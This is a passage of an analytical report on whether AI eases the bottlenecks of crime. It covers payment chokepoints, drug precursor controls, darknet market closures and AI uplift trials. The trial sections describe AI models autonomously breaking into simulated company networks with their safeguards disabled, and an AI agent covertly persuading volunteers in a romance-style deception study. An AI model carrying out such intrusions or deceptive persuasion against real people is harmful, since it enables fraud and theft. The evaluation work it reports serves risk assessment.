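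In September 2026, the United States acted against Xinbi by imposing sanctions, taking $52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets and obtaining a warrant to seize the Telegram channels (Reddick, 2026, *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*). The money equals about a day and a half of Xinbi's transactions. This action targeted both the meeting place and the funds, so it should be a more informative test than Telegram's ban, provided someone also measures the smaller markets. Much of the existing data comes from Elliptic, which helped carry out the seizure.

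### Garantex and frozen stablecoins

All payments on the guarantee marketplaces are in USDT, a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to hold a fixed value) pegged to the US dollar at one to one. The company that issues it, Tether, can freeze the USDT at any address, which nobody can do with Bitcoin.

Tether used that power against Garantex, a Russian exchange that had handled at least $96 billion since 2019. In March 2025, American authorities seized the exchange's three web domains and froze more than $26 million, according to Willkie's *DOJ announces the seizure of domains associated with cryptocurrency exchange Garantex* (2025). Crystal Intelligence, a blockchain analysis company, found that a successor called Grinex went live four days later. Someone had registered its domain in 2024 and set up its email that December. Garantex moved its customers' balances to Grinex through A7A5, a stablecoin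 tied to the rouble, according to Global Ledger's *Same Garantex, Different Sauce. "New" Russian Exchange Grinex Launched*.

Early figures made the seizure look more effective than it was. When Global Ledger published its analysis, Grinex had received about $41.7 million in USDT, roughly one day's business for Garantex, which had processed $14.5 billion in 2024. But by June the Financial Times had found that Grinex had moved billions of dollars, according to ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils* (2025). These figures don't cover comparable periods or currencies, so the share of Garantex's business that survived is uncertain.

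The $26 million was less than one day of Garantex's average turnover in 2024, whereas a counterfeiter's bank might keep 9 to 18 days' revenue. This comparison somewhat understates the damage to Garantex, because most of an exchange's turnover is its customers' money and the exchange earns only a fee. But customers may also bear part of the loss, and an operator who can pass losses on to them has less reason to stop.

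Freezes could probably do more, because USDT is hard to replace. Lawfare notes that Huione had launched its own stablecoin, which it claimed nobody could freeze, yet merchants kept trading in USDT. Presumably they wanted a coin that everyone else would accept. Tether is therefore a good candidate for a chokepoint, but a freeze works only if investigators identify the address before the owner empties it.

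### Britain's reimbursement rule

Since October 2024, Britain has instead required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most customers whom a fraudster tricks into authorising a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that received the money pays half. Receiving firms had generally paid nothing before, so the rule gave them a direct reason to look for money mules among their own customers.

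The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to measure the effect. Frontier used data from firms that handle 95% of the market and counted scams by the date they happened, allowing for a regular summer peak. Monthly losses in the rule's first year were about 21% lower than in 2023, or £73 million over a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. (The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* gives a fall of nearly 35,000 scams, apparently by confusing the size of the fall with the level that the monthly figure fell to.)

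The rule applied to every firm at once, leaving no untreated group, so Frontier Economics compared firms that had more to lose with firms that had less. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud reduced them by between 52% and 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest reduction was 23%, and some had none. The incentive could explain this pattern, but so could chance, since firms with unusually bad figures in one year tend to improve in the next. Some weaker firms may also have been about to upgrade their controls anyway. The interviews make the incentive a more convincing explanation. One firm that had not been in the voluntary refund scheme called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls.

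Some fraud moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. After several fairly stable years, losses through international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, it offset just over half of the £73 million fall. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose even more, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since mid-2023. Most of these payments are already in Frontier's total, so other domestic scams must have fallen by more than £73 million.

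Fraudsters also adapted within the domestic system. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in low-value scams, and some fraudsters appear to have asked for several small payments instead of one large one. When payments are smaller, the number of scams can rise while losses fall.

The overall gain to society is less certain than the fall in fraud. The rule costs firms an extra £44–56 million a year, mostly for prevention and handling claims. Adding £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracting the £39 million rise in international losses gives a net result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier thinks fraud would have grown without the rule, partly because of AI, which would make the true benefit larger, but it cannot say by how much. It also has little data on investment scams, which victims may take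 18 months to report. Claims have been fairly steady more recently, with the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) counting about 58,400 reimbursable claims closed in the first quarter of 2026, 6% fewer than two quarters earlier.

### What decides how much crime moves

Four conditions seem to explain much of the variation between these cases: how many usable substitutes there were, how long it took to switch, how much money was forfeited and how persistent enforcement was.

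| Case | Substitutes | Time to replace | Money lost | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit software | Few willing banks | Weeks | Up to 18 days' revenue | Every new account | Card sales collapsed |
| Online pharmacies | Few willing banks | Weeks | Up to 18 days' revenue | Patchy | Most moved to another bank |
| Booters | New PayPal accounts, Bitcoin | About 2 to 5 days | Balance in the account | Continuous | vDOS's revenue halved |
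| Huione Guarantee | Many marketplaces, one part-owned | Days | Little | One ban | Volume recovered |
| Garantex | A prepared successor | Four days | Under a day's turnover | Seizure and sanctions | Billions moved, share unknown |
| British transfer scams | International and crypto payments | Probably short | Little for the fraudster | Continuous, by banks | Losses down 21%, partly displaced |

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions that often occur together, so the table suggests a pattern but doesn't measure how much each condition matters. The software and pharmacy cases are the closest match because both depended on the same card networks and a similar set of banks.

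A substitute payment method helps criminals only if the people on the other side of the payment will use it. Bitcoin was available to every booter customer, but most of those who had paid through PayPal didn't want to use it. Huione's merchants, by contrast, could move to Tudou without changing how they paid or were paid.

How much forfeited money hurts a seller depends on its profit margin. If complaints close every merchant account within 90 days, a seller can lose the full 10% that banks hold back, plus the sales it misses while looking for a new bank. A business with a 5% profit margin can't survive that, but one with a 40% margin can. AI could therefore weaken payment controls by making advertising or customer service cheaper, which would raise margins and let offenders afford to lose more accounts.

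AI could also shorten replacement times, for example by producing identity documents for opening new accounts. In the booter calculation, accounts lasted three days, replacements took five, and PayPal was unavailable 63% of the time. If replacement took half a day, PayPal would be unavailable only 14% of the time. To get back to 63%, PayPal would have to close each account within about seven hours.

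## Natural experiments: chemical and supply controls in drug markets

Synthetic drugs are a good test of what limits a crime once the know-how is common. In 2010, the United States had 15,256 methamphetamine laboratory incidents, according to the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, so many people knew how to make the drug. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes the process as relatively simple, though hazardous. Making the precursors, however, takes a complex, large-scale industrial plant. If AI could teach anyone to make a drug, the new producer would still have to obtain the chemicals, move the product, find partners who don't cheat and avoid arrest.

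Governments have abruptly cut the supply of these chemicals several times, and researchers have tracked drug prices, purity and hospital admissions afterward. The results measure harm more directly than studies of lost payment services, which mostly measure criminals' revenue.

### How a drug's price builds up

In 1986 the drug policy researchers Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman proposed the "risks and prices" theory. Dealers want compensation for the risk of prison and violence, just as miners want extra pay for dangerous work, and they pass the cost on to their customers. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) returns to the theory with 25 more years of evidence and gives these purity-adjusted prices for cocaine.

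| Stage | Price per pure kilogram | Share of retail price |
|---|---|---|
| Farm in Colombia | $800 | 0.7% |
| Export from Colombia | $2,400 | 2% |
| Sale by the kilogram in Los Angeles | $19,000 | 16% |
| Sale by the ounce in Los Angeles | $27,000 | 22% |
| Retail in the United States | $122,000 | 100% |

More than three-quarters of the retail price is added after the last wholesale sale. Caulkins and Reuter explain this with a hypothetical smuggler who wants $5 million a year for the risk and a street dealer who wants $50,000. The smuggler handles 500 kilograms, so the risk adds $10 to each gram. The dealer sells half a kilogram, so it adds $100 to each gram. Transport itself costs almost nothing. A courier company would carry a legal kilogram from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, but a kilogram of cocaine rose in price by about $13,500 on the same journey.

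In the additive model, each stage simply passes on its costs, so a change early in the chain barely affects the final price. Free coca leaves would make cocaine less than 1% cheaper on the street, and a fivefold rise in the export price would make it about 8% more expensive. In the multiplicative model, dealers' costs rise in proportion to the drug's value, for instance because valuable stock attracts thieves. If heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 at retail, and the border price rises by half, the additive model predicts a 5% rise at retail and the multiplicative model predicts 50%. Cocaine prices in the 1980s fitted the multiplicative model better, but Caulkins and Reuter point out that something else may have lowered prices at every level, and they leave the question open. The multiplicative model can't be literally true for a step that becomes free, because it would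 make the whole drug free.

Their breakdown of cocaine's costs in 1990 suggests that AI could save little. Compensation for the risk of violence made up 33% of the retail price, and compensation for the risk of prison 24%. The violence figure comes from Washington at the height of the cocaine boom and is probably too high for other places. Retail labour took 13%, labour at higher levels about 3%, and money laundering 2–4%. If AI did all the higher-level work and the laundering for free, costs would fall by only 5–7%. It could save much more only by making arrest or robbery less likely. The low price of laundering also suggests that cash-out did not constrain this trade.

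Skill was not the binding constraint either. Caulkins and Reuter review studies of imprisoned dealers, which often report that the work needs few specialised abilities. A high-level dealer needs a source and some customers, and usually gets both by working with someone already in the business. In a young market, a shortage of people with these connections can limit how fast drug use spreads. In a mature market, most dealers could quickly sell more, so the trade has spare capacity and arrests remove little of it. A city of a million people might have 3,300 cocaine sellers, and a large police operation arrests a few hundred. Between 1985 and 2005, an American cocaine seller's risk of prison probably rose more than fivefold, yet the price of cocaine fell by three-quarters. *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, a later review, also finds little evidence that tougher enforcement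 raises prices.

As with payment processing, however, a cheap input can still be indispensable, and nobody can make a synthetic drug without its precursor.

### The 1995 action against methamphetamine suppliers

In mid-1995 the US government acted against the companies that supplied methamphetamine producers with their main precursor. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) uses California data to compare the market before and after. The price tripled and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to the drug fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and use among people under arrest by 55%. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

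The price returned to its old level within four months, but purity, admissions and arrests took about 18 months to nearly return to their old levels. If the price is per gram as sold, with no adjustment for purity, buyers paid the usual amount for a weaker drug during much of that time, so the price alone would understate how long the disruption lasted.

Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, call the US Drug Enforcement Administration's action "quite possibly the DEA's greatest success". They attribute the success to how few companies supplied the chemical, and doubt that the approach would work as well for cocaine or heroin, whose raw materials come from many sources. In this report's terms, the precursor was a chokepoint, but it can't have been the binding constraint before the action, or at least not one that was expensive to overcome, because use had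 been growing.

Other measurements of the same event are less dramatic. In Caulkins and Reuter's figures, the average price was 59% higher in 1995 than in 1994. A brief tripling could produce that increase, since a price that triples and returns to normal over four months raises the year's average by between a third and two-thirds, depending on how fast it falls. But *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003) cites another official series in which the price did not rise in 1995.

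Reuter and Caulkins were responding to a study by Cunningham and Liu, who had found sharp falls in hospital admissions after precursor controls in 1989, 1995 and 1997. They compared methamphetamine with other drugs, which the controls should not have affected. The emergency department figures count visits in which staff recorded the drug.

| Change after the control | 1989 | 1995 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
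| Methamphetamine hospital admissions, western states | −35% | −48% to −71% | −38% to −61% |
| Methamphetamine emergency visits, national | −40% | −31% | −33% |
| Emergency visits for other drugs, national | −25% | +6% | +4% |
| Methamphetamine deaths, six cities | +9% | −4% | −23% |

Relative to other drugs, emergency visits for methamphetamine fell by about 20% in 1989 and 35% in each of the later years. Much of the apparent effect in 1989 was therefore probably due to something else, such as the campaign against Colombian cocaine traffickers that began that summer. The 1995 drop still appears when methamphetamine is compared with other drugs. Deaths fell by only 4%, which is weaker evidence, though a change that lasted a few months could easily be hidden in annual totals for six cities.

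Reuter and Caulkins also argue that the benefit depends on the whole period of reduced harm, not just its lowest point. If admissions fall by half immediately, then recover steadily over 18 months, the total reduction equals four and a half months of normal admissions. The costs to legitimate buyers of the chemical may last much longer.

### Methamphetamine production moves to Mexico

According to Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, each of four federal laws between 1988 and 2000 left some products unregulated, and producers switched to those. As a result, small laboratories came to rely on ordinary cold medicines. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of these medicines, for example by limiting how much one customer could buy and requiring pharmacies to keep them out of reach.

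Because the states acted at different times, the researchers could compare states that already had a law with those that did not, which is more reliable than a before-and-after comparison. The laws reduced the number of laboratories in a state by 36%. Domestic production fell less, by an estimated 25%, because the laws affected small laboratories most. But the researchers found no rise in the quality-adjusted price, no significant change in the drug test results of workers and hospital patients, and no change in drug arrests. Users evidently got the drug from elsewhere, and the DEA reported more imports from Mexico at about the same time. The laws still had a benefit, because methamphetamine laboratories leave toxic waste.

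Mexico then tightened controls on imports of the chemicals. The US Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States* reports that Mexican methamphetamine production declined in 2007 and early 2008, and that the American price peaked in 2007. American users and dealers made up part of the shortfall by producing more themselves. By late 2008 Mexican producers had adapted, and the price fell through 2009. American production didn't shrink when imports of the drug from Mexico returned, so for a while the control had added a second source of supply. Police seized more laboratories in 2009 than in 2008.

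Over two decades, methamphetamine production shifted from the United States to Mexico, according to *Methamphetamine supply in North America*, a report by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). American laboratory incidents fell by 80% between 2010 and 2017, to 3,036. The UNODC report puts the purity of methamphetamine across the United States at around 95% from 2021 to 2024. In 1995, a shortage of chemicals had reduced purity to 20%. Seizures have fallen recently, but purity of around 95% is hard to reconcile with a serious shortage.

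Chemical controls seem to have changed who makes methamphetamine more than how much people use. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* describes a similar pattern in the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the market. After new rules on precursors, organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved, and poisonings did not clearly fall. If that is typical, controls mainly exclude people who know how to make the drug but have no supply network. AI would create more such people, so the controls could limit its effect on novices even where they don't reduce the total supply.

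AI might also help established producers adapt to new controls. Routine production needs little new knowledge, but finding another supplier or changing the process after a new control needs more. Adapting took up to 18 months after the 1995 action and perhaps a year or two in Mexico. If AI halved that time, a control like the one in 1995 would prevent the equivalent of a little over two months of normal admissions instead of four and a half. Nobody has measured such an effect, and finding a willing supplier depends partly on contacts that a model can't provide.

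### The fentanyl shortage

Fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid, is a more recent and much larger case. American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold over 15 years and peaked at 76,000 in 2023. They began to fall in mid-2023, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by over a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that a major disruption of the trade caused much of the fall. Its co-authors include Reuter and Caulkins, who had spent decades documenting how rarely supply controls work for long.

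*Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) summarises several kinds of evidence from the study. The average purity of fentanyl powder in police seizures fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 11% at the end of 2024. Dealers often respond to a shortage by diluting a drug instead of raising its price. The number of fentanyl seizures fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024, although the police had every reason to keep looking. Reddit users began complaining of a fentanyl "drought" in July 2023, and the researchers read the posts to check that they concerned fentanyl. Complaints became so common that moderators banned them for a time, and they surged again after the ban ended in mid-2024.

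If the number of seizures tracks the volume on sale, the purity and seizure figures together imply that the amount of pure fentanyl fell by about 72%. This estimate is crude because some seizures come from wholesalers, whose powder is purer, so a change in their share of seizures would distort the average purity. However, purity fell in pills as well as powder.

Most fentanyl in the United States comes from Mexican laboratories, while Canadian traffickers largely make their own. A police campaign in Mexico or a war between cartels should therefore not have affected Canada. Yet opioid deaths there began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, and hospital admissions and ambulance calls followed the same pattern. Mexican and Canadian producers both depended on chemicals from China, so a change in that supply could explain the declines in both the United States and Canada. But Canada can't serve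 as an untreated comparison group, and anything else the two countries shared could also have caused the declines.

The evidence for a shortage is better than the evidence that the Chinese government caused it. Petrova connects the shortage to the November 2023 summit where Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to cooperate on drugs. But the complaints on Reddit and the fall in deaths both began four months earlier, so the summit could have prolonged the shortage but can't have started it. An earlier cause is possible, since United Nations members placed three more fentanyl precursors under international control in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Illicit Fentanyl and Mexico's Role*. China also removed online advertisements for precursors, shut marketplaces and sent warnings to chemical companies. In 2025 the DEA described Chinese suppliers as wary of selling to foreign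 buyers. Vangelov and colleagues write only that the disruption was "possibly tied to Chinese government actions".

### Other explanations for the fall in deaths

Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that lower purity doesn't prove lower supply, since dealers may sell just as many bags with less fentanyl in each. The number of bags may not have fallen, but an overdose depends on how much fentanyl a person takes. Filter also notes that Reddit users don't represent everyone who uses fentanyl, which Vangelov and colleagues acknowledge. Urine tests from patients help with both problems. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* reports lower concentrations in people entering treatment in the Chicago area, based on what they had taken rather than what police had seized.

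The timing of the decline across the United States is a harder problem for the shortage explanation. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, a re-examination of the purity data, points out that overdose deaths in some states peaked as early as 2021 and then declined gradually. A shortage that began in 2023 can't explain those peaks. The paper also quotes the original study's correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths, which means purity statistically accounts for about 14% of the variation in deaths between 2019 and 2024. This is weaker evidence against the shortage explanation than it seems, because those years include the pandemic and a long period when fentanyl was still reaching new areas. According to *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, fentanyl appeared on the East Coast around 2017 and spread westward, so deaths in eastern states may have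 peaked before the shortage. If so, part of the national decline had other causes.

The end of the pandemic is one possible explanation for the recent fall in overdose deaths. The public health researchers Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal had earlier shown that American overdose deaths followed an exponential curve for decades. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of drug enforcement, reports that they argue the pandemic pushed deaths above this curve and the fall is partly a return to it. The pandemic may also have killed many of the people at highest risk, leaving fewer to die later. Fortune's *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (2026) describes another paper in which Burke and Jalal link the trend to the government's pandemic stimulus payments.

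A return to the curve doesn't explain the whole fall. Friedman, Palamar and colleagues (2026), in *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve*, found that deaths in 2024 fell significantly below the curve, the first time they had done so by a large amount. Earlier deaths among the most vulnerable could account for some of that gap, but so could a shortage.

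There may also be fewer users. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites survey estimates that the number of Americans with opioid use disorder fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019, and mentions a 2022 model that correctly predicted that opioid deaths would peak in 2023. But the number of users normally changes slowly, and deaths fell by a third in about 18 months. It is also hard to explain such a fast decline by treatment and overdose prevention, which expanded over many years. Brookings' *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* examined two policies aimed at reducing demand or the risk of death and concluded that neither was likely to have had a substantial effect.

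The critics' most important point for policy is that a shortage may not last. The Cato Institute expects suppliers in India, Myanmar and elsewhere to replace Chinese ones, and some producers to switch to synthetic opioids that don't need the same chemicals. Filter notes that after China banned carfentanil, a relative of fentanyl, overdose deaths dipped in 2018 but rose again in 2019. Friedman and colleagues found that deaths from stimulants without fentanyl made up a growing share of the total in 2024, although total deaths fell.

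So far, the decline in overdose deaths has lasted longer than the effects of earlier chemical controls on methamphetamine. Those effects disappeared within 6 to 24 months. Opioid deaths fell from 79,002 in 2023 to 53,772 in 2024, and partial figures for 2025 show a further fall. Deaths from all drugs fell from about 110,000 in the 12 months to June 2023 to about 72,000 in the 12 months to August 2025. Either the chemicals were unusually hard to replace, or other causes kept deaths falling after the market had adapted. By January 2026 the decline had slowed, and Reuter and his colleagues told Fortune that producers in Canada and Mexico may have found alternative sources.

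The shortage probably explains a substantial part of the fall, though how large a part is unknown, because no other proposed cause accounts as well for the simultaneous changes in purity, seizures and users' complaints. Producers still knew how to make fentanyl in 2023, so if this explanation is correct, a scarcity of materials alone limited harm on a scale of tens of thousands of deaths a year.

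### Closures of online drug markets

Police have also tried to close the places where drugs are sold. Online drug markets are websites, reachable only through anonymising software, where sellers advertise drugs that they then send by post. The FBI shut the first large one, Silk Road, in October 2013. Soska and Christin (2015) tracked sales on 16 of these markets and found that the trade soon recovered on rival sites. Total sales were generally between $300,000 and $500,000 a day and at times reached $650,000.

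In November 2014 an international police campaign, Operation Onymous, closed several markets at once. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) found that its effect was limited in time and scope. Many dealers retired soon afterwards, but prices did not rise, which suggests that the remaining dealers had enough stock to serve everyone.

Closing a website leaves the drugs and the buyers in place. Software and hosting are cheap, and sellers can advertise on several sites at once, so a website is much easier to replace than a scarce precursor. AI could make replacement even easier, since building and running a website is mostly computer work, but this would help the trade only a little because it already had more sites than it needed.

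In 2017 Dutch police secretly took over an online market called Hansa and ran it for about a month. Meanwhile, the FBI and its partners closed AlphaBay, the largest market, and many of its users moved to Hansa, where the police collected their messages and addresses. Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) tracked sellers who moved to a third site, Dream Market. Sellers from AlphaBay mostly kept their old names, while those from Hansa were more likely to change their names or the encryption keys that proved their identity, which meant giving up the reputation they had built with customers. Moving to a new website doesn't restore that reputation, so the seller has to earn it again through further sales.

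## Controlled experiments: how much AI helps with single steps

Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much easier AI makes a step. One group does a task with AI and another does the same task without it. If people are assigned to the groups at random, a clear difference between the groups is almost certainly due to the AI.

That difference applies to one task, not to the whole crime. If AI doubles the share of break-ins that succeed, a group with enough spare capacity in its later steps could collect twice as many ransoms, while a group whose later steps are already at capacity would collect no more. A trial of break-ins would give the same result for both groups. No trial measures how many more people would attempt the crime.

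### The cost of each phase of a cyberattack

A trial is more useful if it tests a step that matters. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) propose a method, developed at Google DeepMind, for finding such steps. They collect typical attacks, identify the phases that are hardest for the attacker, test AI models on those phases, and estimate how far the models could reduce the cost of an attack. They chose seven types of attack, including phishing and the use of previously unknown software flaws, based on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

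Rodriguez and colleagues divided each attack into the seven phases of a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Ten of Google's offensive security experts then estimated how many days of work and how much money it would take to repeat thirteen famous attacks without AI. The researchers priced the work at a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any phase that accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

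| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks where it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious software | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the victim | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to run it | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | Directs the infected machines | 6% | 3 |
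| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys data | 18% | 5 |

The average attack had two or three bottlenecks, so "bottleneck" here means an expensive phase, not the single step that limits output. But Amdahl's law can still be applied, because it uses each phase's share of the cost. If AI made weaponization free, the same budget would pay for at most 1.6 times as many attacks, or 2.2 times if reconnaissance were free too.

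Even these ceilings are probably too high for crimes that have to make money, because the chain ends when the attacker steals or damages the data and leaves out negotiation and cash-out. If those two steps cost as much as the chain's seven phases combined, weaponization would be 18% of the total, and making it free would raise output by at most 22%.

The thirteen attacks are also unusual, because Rodriguez and colleagues picked them for their exceptional impact. Several were state operations, such as the sabotage program Stuxnet. Weaponization cost about $207,000 on average in these attacks, whereas the NCSC and NCA mention ransomware source code on sale for $2,000. A criminal who buys the software has already avoided most of the cost that AI might save. A single case can also distort the averages. Without the SolarWinds espionage campaign, the last phase's average share of the cost falls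 from 18% to 11%, which implies that this phase made up about 97% of the cost of that attack.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that is now long out of date. It solved 11 of 50 challenges. It did best at avoiding detection, succeeding 40% of the time, compared with 6% for exploiting software flaws. Avoiding detection matters most in the installation and command-and-control phases, which together made up only 10% of the cost. But cost is a poor guide to the importance of these phases, because an intruder who gets noticed can lose the work done in all the earlier phases.

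### Volunteers attacking test systems

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave hacking challenges to 157 people of varying skill, half of whom could use AI. Their study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, was for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Three of the challenges were complete attack chains, and AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people finished those three.

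On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. This is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because AI could have taken people most of the way through without increasing the number who finished.

If the figures of 18 and 5 points are right, AI would add more attacks by novices than by skilled people whenever the number of novices trying was more than 28% of the number of skilled people trying. In the simple O-ring model, people who are already competent gain most, but that model covers the whole workflow. A novice who finishes a test chain still has no launderer and no reputation with other criminals.

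AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the AI gave novices some basic skills or the motivation to keep going. Such an effect would increase the number of people who begin an attack more than the number who complete one.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither result was statistically significant. The comparison may understate the gain because it covers only people who finished. If AI allowed some weaker participants to finish, they were probably slow and lowered the AI group's average speed.

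The models' safeguards also reduced the effect. Half of the people with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore provides little evidence of what the same people could do with a model that never refuses.

### AI attacking simulated networks alone

In 2026 AISI found that the best models could carry out long attacks without human help. It tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a model from Anthropic was the first to complete it, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer version of that model. The figures for Zero Energy, the hardest range, come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra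 Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

| 2026 | Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

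Small gains in reliability compound over 32 steps. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, a model would have to succeed at each one 96.3% of the time to complete 30% of its runs, and 98.4% of the time to complete 60%. That improvement would double the number of complete attacks, but a test of any single step would barely detect it.

According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this range has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't deliberately plant a way in. The models found routes nobody had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Twelve successes in twelve attempts don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

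If criminals had such a model without its safeguards, taking over a network could cost them less than the access they buy from brokers. Ransomware affiliates now earn most of the ransom for their skill at these takeovers. If takeovers became that cheap, the number of victims could rise a great deal, but the gangs' income would still depend on how many victims pay, which a cyber range doesn't simulate.

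AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the public versions. Criminals might use open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that these models trail the leading ones by about seven months on AISI's ranges. If that gap holds, an open-weight model would solve Zero Energy around July 2027. This is a rough guess, because AISI has few ranges and cautioned after an earlier comparison that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps.

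The absence of defenders is a bigger limitation. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching Zero Energy and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The earlier ranges begin after the attacker has gained access, as AISI explains, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% risk that a defender would notice the intruder and end the attack, a model that completes 60% of undefended runs would complete about 12%. But at $50 a run, an attacker could afford to try eight or nine companies for each success. Detection would be a much stronger limit if it also led to arrests or warned the other companies.

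### Phishing emails and romance scams

Much of the work in fraud is persuasion, which trials can test fairly cheaply. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) measured how many people clicked a link in different kinds of phishing email. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding's group, 2024) made a similar comparison with newer models.

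| Share of recipients who clicked | 2023 trial | 2024 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Generic scam emails | 19–28% | 12% |
| Emails by AI | 30–44% | 54% |
| Emails by human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| Emails by AI with human input | 43–81% | 56% |

AI caught up with the experts between the two trials, partly because its click rate rose by 17 points and partly because theirs fell by 20, measured from the middle of the 2023 ranges. The recipients and emails presumably differed between the trials, so comparisons within a year are more reliable than comparisons between years.

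AI of this standard saves labour for a fraudster who already writes as well as an expert, but it doesn't win them more clicks. It gets 4.5 times as many clicks for someone who would otherwise send generic scam emails. Neither trial measured what happened after the click. A real thief would also need the recipient to give up a password, and would then need a way to get the money out, which seems to have been the harder part around 2010.

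Romance-baiting scams rely much more on conversation. The scammer builds a relationship over weeks or months, then steers the victim towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into scam compounds. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and built their trust. The other 13% ran the operation, took the victims' money and laundered it.

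The researchers then asked 22 volunteers to exchange text messages with two partners for a week, without telling them that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported significantly more trust in the AI than in the human.

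The size of this advantage is uncertain. The sample was small, and the AI recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, each with a different pretext, so some volunteers may have preferred one app. The human partners had six hours of training and far less practice than real scammers. The volunteers had also agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas many real targets stop replying early. On the other hand, the volunteers were probably more used to digital technology than typical victims, which would make them harder to deceive.

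For ethical reasons, the experiment left out the theft. Installing a free app costs the volunteer nothing, and no bank can block it. In the compounds, senior staff take over for the theft, which insiders told Gressel and colleagues is too important to leave to anyone else.

If AI did all the work of the 87% and the people it replaced could do the remaining work, the same staff could run nearly eight times as many scams, by Amdahl's law. But most of those people follow scripts and have never handled the final stage. If they can't learn it, the number of scams can grow only until the 39 or so senior people run out of time. AI could still raise income per scam by giving the senior people more trusting or wealthier victims to choose from.

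### Novices in a laboratory

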